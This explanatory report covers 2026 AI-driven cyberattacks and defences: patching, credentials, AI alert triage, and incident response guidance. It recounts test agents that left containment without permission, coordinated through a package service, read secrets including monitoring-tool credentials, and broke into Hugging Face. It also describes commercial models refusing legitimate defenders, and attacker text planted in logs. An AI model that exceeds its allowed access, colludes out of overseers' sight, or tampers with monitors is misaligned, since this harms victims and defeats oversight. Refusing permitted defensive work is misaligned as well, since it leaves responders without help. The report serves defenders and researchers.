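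Strong authentication makes a stolen password less useful. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, often a code sent to a phone, but a fake login page can trick someone into entering that code. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware keys, work only with the genuine site, so the user has no code to enter on a fake one. CISA also tells organisations to remove older login methods. If an organisation issues hardware keys to everyone but leaves an old email login open, the keys add little protection because an AI agent will probably find that login.

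Programs and AI agents can't tap a hardware key, so one remedy for them is a credential that expires within hours or minutes. OpenAI's case shows the danger of long-lived credentials. On 9 July its package service issued agents access tokens valid for a year. The agents had also repeatedly found other people's working credentials in public places. If those credentials had expired an hour after being created, most would probably have been useless by the time an agent found them.

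Short lifetimes help less against an intruder who is already inside. An agent that makes several requests a second can do a lot with a freshly stolen one-hour credential before it expires. Short lifetimes also fail if the intruder obtains the key used to sign new credentials. OpenAI's agents did this, and could then make themselves administrator credentials whenever they needed them. The FBI reports a similar criminal intrusion, which used keys that the victim had not changed. Signing keys therefore need the strictest protection, and an organisation that suspects a break-in has to replace them along with the passwords.

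Network segmentation divides a network into parts and controls what can pass between them. In an undivided office network of 50 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to reach the other 49. If the office splits the network into five segments of ten, the intruder can try to reach only the other nine in that segment, plus whatever the rules allow in other segments. The benefit depends on those rules. If every segment can reach the same backup server with the same password, an intruder could use that server to move between segments. CISA advises giving internet-facing equipment access only to the internal resources it needs, because intruders often get in through that equipment.

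### How quickly to patch

CISA (2026) set the clearest official deadline in June, before the autumn's attacks, when it ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* gives the new deadline as three days. Agencies judge urgency by four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much damage they could do with it.

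The order binds only civilian agencies, but Inside Privacy reports that CISA "strongly encourages" others to follow it and has linked it to AI's effect on the number of known flaws and how quickly attackers exploit them. FedRAMP (2026), which vets cloud services for the US government, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after AI models beat AISI's hardest test network, Britain's NCSC called for patching within hours.

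In the PaperCut case in August, a security company was tracking the larger campaign by the fourth day after disclosure, so a customer who met a three-day deadline might have narrowly avoided it. The deadline would not have helped against the earlier attackers, who were exploiting the flaws before disclosure.

The four criteria also rate each flaw separately, which is a weakness against agents that combine minor flaws. Organisations have to defer some fixes when software makers release patches at record rates. But before deferring one, an organisation can check whether an attacker could use the affected machine to reach something important, and block that route if the patch has to wait.

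### Costs and limits

Research requires internet access, partly because neither a human programmer nor an AI agent can do much programming without installing libraries. Cutting a test off from the internet completely makes it safer, but the test may then understate the danger, since a real attacker can download tools.

Tighter containment can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent, as it did with OpenAI's impossible spreadsheet task in May. A developer who removes internet access from thousands of existing tasks will make some of them impossible in the same way. Developers therefore need to check the tasks whenever they change the restrictions, and to give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't finish.

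Patches sometimes break the systems they are meant to protect. If one update in 500 causes an outage and a company installs 1,000 a month, it should expect two outages a month. Waiting a week lets other customers discover the bad updates first, but it also gives attackers another week to exploit the unpatched flaws. A common compromise is to install an update on a few machines, check that they still work and then update the rest. This is much harder in three hours than in three days, particularly for a hospital or a factory that can't restart its machines whenever it likes.

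The amount of work is growing as well. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers hidden flaws in quick succession. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* describes the wave as addressing decades of technical debt, the backlog of problems left by shortcuts and postponed upgrades. Organisations have to clear much of that backlog in a short time, and many do not have the staff.

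The dental practice has no IT staff, and its contractor visits once a month, so it can reliably meet a three-day deadline only if updates install automatically. Automatic updates will occasionally break the booking page, but that is usually better for a dentist than losing the patient records. The practice could also hand the work to a cloud supplier that patches its own systems. This makes sense for most small firms, but it concentrates risk in the supplier. The FBI describes a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service that gave attackers a way into more than 2,250 customer environments.

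Some equipment can't be updated quickly, or ever. The practice's X-ray machine may run an operating system whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago, and a new machine costs far more than a security contractor. CISA suggests removing a system that an organisation can't patch, or adding other protections around it. The practice could put the machine on its own network segment, with no internet access and only one permitted connection, to the server that stores its images. The machine would still have its flaws, but an intruder would have to reach it before exploiting them.

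The NCSC has forecast that by 2027 AI tools will almost certainly increase attacks on systems without up-to-date security fixes. More recently, it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. Segmentation delays the need to replace old equipment, but someone eventually has to pay for the replacement.

### Evidence that the controls work against agents

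There is little direct evidence on how well such limits work. The FBI reports that in at least one ARTEX case, endpoint protection (security software on individual machines) blocked the attackers' attempts to move to the servers that manage a network's accounts, but it does not say how often such software succeeds. It also reports that attackers have searched networks for Windows machines that lacked one particular protection product. This suggests that the software hinders them, and that if an organisation protects 95% of its machines, intruders may work from the other 5%.

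The NCSC judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all the agent-assisted attacks it had seen. This deserves some weight because the agency's staff handle real incidents, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened. Nobody has published a comparison of how similar organisations with and without these controls fare when agents attack them.

Tests on simulated or hardened targets give mixed results. GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, which supports the case for hardening. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's Zero Energy network, which shows that a strong design can't be relied on to stop the best models if nobody is monitoring the network. The targets may also have differed in how thoroughly their builders had secured them.

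Short-lived credentials and the three-day deadline are supported only by advice and plausible reasoning, although the PaperCut timeline makes a good case for speed. Researchers could at least test the deadline by comparing the change in break-ins at federal agencies after June with the change at state governments, which face many of the same attackers but don't have to meet the deadline.

OpenAI's new containment is mostly a design so far. When OpenAI described it in August, parts were still being built, and the company wrote that an agent in control of an entire cluster "should" find few or no paths out. The engineers who built the July sandbox presumably expected the same. It would be more convincing to have capable agents try to escape and publish how far they got. OpenAI is developing continuous tests by AI agents that could provide such evidence.

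## Using AI agents for defence

OpenAI's continuous tests of its own containment are one of five jobs that defenders now give to AI agents.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Source code and a working copy of the software | Confirmed flaws with tested patches | Whether a patch goes live |
| Sorting alerts | An alert and access to the logs | A verdict to close or escalate | What to do about escalated alerts |
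| Reconstructing an intrusion | Records of the intruder's actions | A timeline and a list of exposed credentials | What to replace and whom to tell |
| Testing one's own defences | Settings, permissions and network connections | Possible attack paths | Which paths to close first |
| Automatic response | A detection | An isolated machine or a revoked credential | The limits, set in advance |

A person usually has a chance to catch a mistake in the first four jobs before it does any damage, but may not in the last one. An agent that is good enough to sort alerts may therefore still be too unreliable to disconnect machines.

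### Finding and fixing vulnerabilities

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a pipeline, the Defense Factory, that runs from finding a flaw to checking the fix. Agents list the company's systems and their owners, then scan the code for possible flaws. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software, which OpenAI discards after the run. A confirmed flaw goes to the system's owner, and agents prepare a patch and test whether it closes the flaw without breaking anything else. A person reviews the patch before it goes live. OpenAI added another check after finding that some patches accepted by engineers were not yet running on all its machines.

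Reproducing reported flaws in running software filters out most false positives. OpenAI reports that agents marked 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings. After that step, only 0.81% were false positives. OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. It does not give the totals behind these percentages.

The rollback rate also shows whether patches break software better than it shows whether they remove flaws. Engineers roll back a patch when something stops working, but a patch that leaves the flaw open may cause no noticeable problem. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on this measure in *SoK*, a review that draws on more than 50,000 sources, when they rate the best AI patching as equal to an expert's.

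The evidence that agents can patch real software at all is firmer. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, were also finding and patching flaws in open-source code by 2025. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in that code, so Lbath and colleagues count results on the planted ones as benchmark results. Planted flaws make scoring easier because the organisers know what is there, but they may not resemble the flaws that programmers leave by accident.

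Success rates depend heavily on what counts as a repair. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), the agent PatchAgent repaired over 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that repair agents tend to make shallow edits, which stop the failure without fixing the underlying defect. Suppose a program crashes on very long names because a routine shared by five web forms can't handle them. A shallow patch rejects long names on one form. The test that used to crash now passes, but an attacker can still crash the program through any of the other four forms.

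Human programmers make the same mistake. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. They also cite a benchmark in which a language model's verdicts on fixes matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. A company that relied on such a model to check 1,000 patches, with no human review, could expect about 150 verdicts that a careful reader would dispute.

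Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. From January to October 2026, the public register of vulnerabilities gained 89,749 entries, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the flaws that finders reported in bulk, while programmes that sent a smaller, selected set got 58 to 94% fixed. The programmes also differed in their targets and in how serious the flaws were. The 26% comes from a project that predates language models, so AI did not create the backlog.

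By contrast, three vendors that used AI to scan their own code shipped many times more fixes than before. OpenAI reports that the payments company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days, with agents writing the patches and people reviewing them. These cases suggest that finding flaws with AI helps most when the organisation that finds them can also change the code. The dental practice can't change its booking software, so it depends on its supplier to find and fix the flaws.

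### Sorting alerts

Security software raises far more alerts than there are attacks. A first-line analyst closes each alert or escalates it for a closer look, and may never see a closed alert again. Missing an attack at this stage is therefore worse than escalating a false alarm.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common designs for AI agents on this task. They replayed logs from a four-day attack and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The agents could search the logs before judging each alert. All five designs used GPT-4.1, by now an old model, and missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

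The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

A redesign with the same model missed only 3.1%. In this design, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The redesign cost about 11 cents per alert, at the top of the range for the older designs.

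The result is less reassuring for the later stages of an attack. Scanning, in which an intruder looks for a way in, produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts. The other two came from an intruder gaining higher privileges, and the redesign missed one of them. But it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied attack activity.

Real workloads also contain a much smaller share of attacks. The redesign wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If a company gets 20,000 alerts a day and 20 come from an attack, agents with the same error rates would escalate about 19 real alerts and 235 false ones. Only about one in 13 escalated alerts would be real. An analyst would much rather read 254 alerts than 20,000, but an escalation alone should not shut down a machine.

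*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports results from live use of a Microsoft agent that re-examines known incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that have the agent, and customers chose which alerts to grade.

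That percentage doesn't measure how much the agent overlooks. To estimate this, Freitas and Gharib hid some of the alerts from ten complex incidents and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity from the raw logs. With GPT-5.4, it recovered about two-thirds of that activity. Investigating one incident took a median of 28 minutes and cost about $2 in model use. That is fast enough to be useful in intrusions like those the FBI described, if something has already flagged the incident.

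### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

In July, Hugging Face used AI to both detect and investigate an intrusion. A language model sorted the signals from its security systems, and the links between several of those signals revealed the intrusion. Agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

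The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It has published no comparison, but the estimate is plausible. At a minute per event, one analyst would need about 283 hours to read 17,000 events, and even a team with good filters would probably need days.

The events also had to be interpreted, because some of them were misleading. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the intruding agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the action. An investigator who only counted the deletion commands would have concluded that the agents were trying to wreck the company's systems.

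The response was slow even though the analysis was fast. The attacking agents broke in on a Saturday and kept working until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that part of the delay was in getting the AI system's findings to a person who could act on them.

### Models that refuse to help defenders

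Hugging Face had first tried to use leading commercial models for the analysis. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI confirmed that this work was under way before OpenAI's team made contact.

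By using its own machines, Hugging Face also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. It advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

Few small organisations could run GLM-5.2, but a much smaller model can do some defensive work. In the alert-sorting study, Tsegai and colleagues ran their redesign with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, and it scored as well as GPT-4.1 on a sample of 300 alerts. Four other open-weight models did much worse, including two several times larger, so a defender needs to test a model on the intended task instead of choosing by size. Good results in sorting alerts may not carry over to reconstructing an intrusion, which is harder.

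The main alternative is to verify the user. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after checking their identities. OpenAI says members still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

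Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June the company began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 into their products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how it expanded the scheme in August to bring its frontier cyber models to more organisations. Access through vendors suits customers such as the dental practice, which would never apply itself but may already pay for security software.

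SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the break-in. The programme already existed when Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. Her complaint was therefore not strictly true, but the programme would have been little use to a company that had not yet joined. Responders need to pass the checks before an incident, and to confirm that the model will accept real attack data.

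Anthropic has been more restrictive, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, though it also has a verification programme for security work, which it expanded in October. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse, but they cite evidence that restrictions delay wider access to similar capabilities by only months. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Mythos Preview reached its partners, built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

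Refusals may still stop an unskilled attacker who can't set up an open-weight model, but a policy that blocks defenders for longer than it blocks criminals does more harm than good. Verified access reduces that harm, though it adds a smaller risk because thieves already steal credentials for AI services and a verified account would be worth more to them.

### Continuous testing and automatic response

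OpenAI's models search the company's systems for attack paths, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. They look for vulnerabilities, configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections. An agent with access to the dental practice's settings could have found the route from the old booking page to the records server in the same way.

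Agents also make tests quicker to set up. OpenAI describes a project with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers set the objectives and GPT-5.5-Cyber helped build a laboratory for finding bugs. The setup took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that doing it by hand would take at least several weeks. An organisation can therefore retest after each change to its network instead of once a year. However, testing agents need strict containment, since the summer's break-ins also began as authorised tests.

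Automatic response goes further than sorting alerts because it changes live systems. Help Net Security reports that AI at OpenAI sorts almost all alerts before analysts see them. Some detections also trigger limited automatic actions, but people still make the high-impact decisions.

Whether to act automatically depends on how reliable the alert is and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, L the loss that acting at once would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of isolating a harmless machine. Automatic isolation is worthwhile on average if:

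p × L > (1 − p) × C

If 80% of alerts are real, as in the grades given by Microsoft's customers, L must be more than a quarter of C. If one in 13 is real, L must be more than 12 times C.

| Machine | Cost of a mistaken isolation | Prevented loss needed if 80% of alerts are real | Prevented loss needed if 1 in 13 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception computer | $200 | $50 | $2,400 |
| Central login server | $500,000 | $125,000 | $6 million |

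With these invented costs, it makes sense to isolate the reception computer automatically even when an alert is fairly doubtful. Isolating the login server requires much better evidence or a person's approval. Actions that are easy to undo have a lower C. For example, an employee can log in again if an agent ends their session by mistake, but restoring an account the agent has deleted may take days.

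There is little evidence from real use. Lbath and colleagues grade the case for detection and response with language models as weak, mainly because it rests on vendors' reports and small tests. They graded 15 kinds of defence, and none of the sources they used for those grades includes a test of the defence against an AI attacker. Alias Robotics did run such tests, but the results varied too widely to be useful for planning.

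### How automated defence fails

An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic response can trigger it on purpose. If a few suspicious login attempts are enough to lock an account, an outsider can lock out the whole staff without knowing any passwords. Limiting how many accounts the system can lock per hour reduces the damage but also slows the response to a real attack on many accounts.

Defensive agents also read text that attackers have written, because logs contain web addresses, file names and email subjects that an attacker can word as they like. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that attackers may control some of what Microsoft's agent reads. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which text planted in logs misled a model helping with security work.

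Microsoft's agent must answer in fixed formats and tie each claim to evidence, and the system suppresses answers that fail these checks. This stops many invented or malformed answers. It helps less when the agent misreads genuine evidence, because a mistaken verdict can still have the right format and cite real log entries.

Withholding persuasive text from the agent that makes the decision may help. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. The alert-sorting redesign similarly hides the first agent's reasoning from the agent that challenges it. Neither measure removes text that an attacker has placed in the evidence.

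A defensive agent's own access is also a danger, because an agent that can isolate any machine and revoke any password has the kind of control an intruder wants. The agent reads text that intruders write, so they could trick it into misusing that access, which is known as a confused deputy attack. The organisation can reduce the risk by separating reading from acting. The agent that reads the logs would choose from a short list of actions, and an ordinary program without a language model would carry them out within fixed limits, such as isolating at most five machines an hour and never the login server. An attacker who fooled the agent could then disrupt a few hours of work but not shut down the company.

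### Whether AI favours attack or defence

OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start, which it calls the defender's window. They can give agents direct access to their own code, and they can use the best models before attackers have equally good open-weight models. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months on twelve security benchmarks. OpenAI sells the models it urges defenders to use, but *The Defender's Window*, by its president, Greg Brockman, also stresses older security controls.

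Eight months is a short time for this work. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures, software makers took a median of 96 to 119 days from report to fix in every year since 2016. Customers then have to install the fix, and an earlier study of large companies found that a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Together, these delays can exceed nine months for the slowest tenth of machines. This sum is rough because the two figures cover different software, but a defender who finds a flaw on the first day could easily still be exposed when the eight months end.

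Attackers don't face this delay because they don't need to test whether an exploit breaks the victim's other software. A published patch also helps them find the vulnerability, and Claude Mythos Preview has written browser exploits from public patches within hours. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025, according to Verizon figures cited by Lbath and colleagues.

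Attackers also need only one unfixed flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI agents could find, and the owner's agents find and fix 80. If an attacker's agents then find ten of the 100 at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the ten is unfixed. If the owner fixes 99, the chance falls to 10%. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from fixing the last 20 flaws.

The assumption that attackers find flaws at random may be too pessimistic. If both sides use similar models, their agents may tend to find the same flaws, so the owner's fixes would remove the flaws attackers were most likely to use. According to a 2017 estimate, somebody else rediscovers about 5.7% of secret zero-days each year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. One case proves little, but frequent rediscovery would favour owners who fix flaws quickly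 and hurt those who leave reported flaws open.

If few flaws remain, agents will eventually find most of them and the surge of reports will end, but if many remain, defenders who fix them one at a time may never catch up. Where the age of the code is known, the number of severe flaws at least ten years old found each month reached 6 to 11 times its 2025 level between July and October 2026. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that the supply is running out. However, discoveries could rise for a few months even if the supply is limited, because it would still take time to run down.

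Tests of models' skills also don't establish whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* cites a 2025 finding that leading agents were notably better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. Models have since become far better at attacks, and the patches that agents write protect systems only once they are installed.

So far, attacks on newly disclosed flaws have not become noticeably faster. For flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of disclosure, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up with more findings, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale. The 2026 figure covers only flaws disclosed by mid-July, so it would mostly miss the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September.

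The balance probably differs between organisations. A browser maker that owns its code and updates its users' browsers automatically can use nearly all of the head start, while a hospital whose equipment no longer gets updates can use almost none.

Better measurements could show which side is gaining:

| Measurement | Sign that defence is gaining | Sign that attack is gaining |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws that equally capable agents find in the same code each year | Falls | Stays level or rises |
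| Share of attackers' zero-days that the owner's agents had already found | Rises | Stays low |
| Share of machines with the fix when attacks begin | Rises | Falls |
| Attackers' success when both sides have the same model and budget | Falls with each new model | Rises with each new model |

Researchers could run the last comparison now on a simulated network such as Zero Energy, with a team of AI defenders and a penalty for every harmless service they shut down. The other comparisons need better records. Fewer than 3% of the vulnerability entries published in 2026 credit an AI system, and most name no tool, so Lbath and colleagues want the records to state which tool found each flaw.

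## Responding to and reporting an incident

The six stages of incident response are preparation, detection, containment, investigation, recovery and reporting. An AI attacker leaves less time for each stage. It also creates work that a human attacker doesn't, such as finding every running copy of the AI.

### Detection and response in July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in gives times for the agents' actions and for OpenAI's own alerts and decisions. Together with Hugging Face's disclosures, these times show where the response was delayed.

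| Date in 2026 | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym test, which continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds a serious compromise of its package service and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the intruders out |
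| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in came on 27 June. Its monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it could connect to. The responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, probably because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Fourteen days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

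The investigation on 5 July found that somebody had gained administrator rights over the package service and created an unauthorised account on it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later. Incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. If that finding had reached them, they would have had a reason to ask why the agents were cooperating, which they could not learn by patching software.

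The tests then ran for 12 days before the next decisive alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping them at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created another administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

Responders took another day to connect the incident to Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. When they contacted the company, it recognised two of the credentials, which it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only to ask about its own data. If Hugging Face had already found the server name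 by then, and the companies had compared technical traces, OpenAI could have stopped the tests before the damage of 19 July.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also suit companies that use such agents.

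The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The actions need not harm outsiders or involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment could qualify. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. By these definitions, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when agents used a flaw in the package service to get onto the internet.

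When an attacker tricks an agent into taking an action, that action counts as instructed. If a stranger emails the dental practice's booking agent and tricks it into forwarding a medical file, the practice has a cybersecurity incident but not, in the agencies' sense, a control incident. The Hugging Face attack was both, because OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face suffered a break-in.

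The examples below show how a developer could apply each practice to a test like OpenAI's.

| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give agents minimal access, single-use machines and a short list of permitted network destinations |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational readiness | Agree on severity scores, run drills and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
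| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Notice when agents leave messages in a service meant for software packages |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Check that monitors catch known break-outs and that agents can't tamper with them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save transcripts and message boards before deleting anything |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down the activity | End the runs and block new ones |
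| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Try to break out of the repaired environment before agents return to it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Compare credentials and server names with the victim |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Tell officials which systems the agents entered and whether the activity has stopped |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish enough for other developers to look for the same problem |

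The fourth practice is easy to overlook. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool responders use to track it.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments. The guidance also calls for independent outside auditors. Critics have complained that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. Knowing how to trace a stolen password doesn't prepare someone to interpret a model's reasoning, or vice versa. In July, OpenAI brought in both the security company CrowdStrike and the AI evaluators.

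### Preparing for an agent

Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware or stolen data, but few have updated them for AI. He recommends a response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI as a starting point. Official guidance is also behind. At a workshop organised by NIST (2026) in May, Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that every phase of the standard response cycle needs rethinking when the system under attack is a model or an agent. NIST's November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of the agency's main response guide as future work.

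The most useful preparation is to make decisions before an incident. In July, agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of a connected group of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Phone calls to get a director's approval for taking a live system offline may use up much of that time. The response plan should name who can disconnect which systems at any hour, and state that nobody will punish them for a reasonable false alarm.

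A drill can test whether that works. In-Q-Tel (2026), an American non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, has designed a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that goes wrong in a high-stakes setting. A company could adapt it to match the speed of an AI agent. While the participants discuss the first alert, the organiser would tell them every ten minutes what else the intruder has reached.

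AI developers also have to decide which team should handle a misbehaving agent. OpenAI found that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its response plan, with triggers for escalation, a list of the teams to involve and clear authority to pause or restart work. One trigger is unauthorised coordination between agents, and the finding of 27 June should have been escalated for that reason.

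*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols for much larger events, in which an AI system that people can no longer constrain could cause catastrophic harm. An ordinary business can't prepare for that alone. The dental practice needs a plan of about a page, with the contractor's emergency number, instructions for switching off the booking agent, and a paper copy of the week's appointments.

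### Detecting the activity and deciding to stop it

AI companies tightened their test environments quickly after the summer's break-ins, but Verma thinks detection has lagged behind. Her essay for the Institute for Security and Technology points out that nobody can contain what they can't see. If she is right, a stronger sandbox may give false confidence, because the logs would show nothing unusual whether the sandbox was sound or had an undetected hole.

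The record of 2026 mostly supports her. OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert from its own systems during the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. AISI caught its agents fairly quickly, but only because they sent data through a network that its security team was watching for other reasons.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already seen the message board and identified the test behind it, so better detection would not have been enough. They needed a rule for what to do next, which OpenAI now has. Its most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the experiment.

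Under the rule, responders need a reason to let a test continue, whereas before they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. They could not have dismissed the alert of 27 June as false, because they knew the activity was real. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the 956 secrets.

OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from an ordinary security tool. The rule would have helped on those days only if it also applied to that tool's alerts.

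An AI agent can also do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI's goal is to send the notification within 30 minutes of the concerning activity surfacing. If the notification and the response each take 30 minutes, the agent has an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer promptly. That seems sensible for most experiments, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and staff can start the run again, but a hospital could not let its patient monitors be shut off this way.

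Companies may struggle to replace AI monitors with people. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. This is risky because a monitor can accept a model's excuses, as one at Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Companies can check a monitor with little effort by planting known violations in the data at random and counting how many it flags. If it misses 20 out of 100, staff know that a week with few flags may still have contained violations.

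### Stopping every copy

In a normal intrusion, containment means closing the intruder's way in, disabling stolen accounts and isolating affected machines. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA wants organisations to take these steps faster when agents are involved. The victim can take these steps but cannot stop the agents themselves. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but only OpenAI, which was running them in a test, could stop them, and it continued the test for another six days.

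An operator with that power still has to find everything that is running. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a company can run thousands of copies from one file. The company usually also has checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and other models derived from the first. Stopping one running copy does not affect the other copies, the checkpoints or the derived models.

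OpenAI began stopping the active test runs on 19 July and blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and any models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had received little traffic. It also moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

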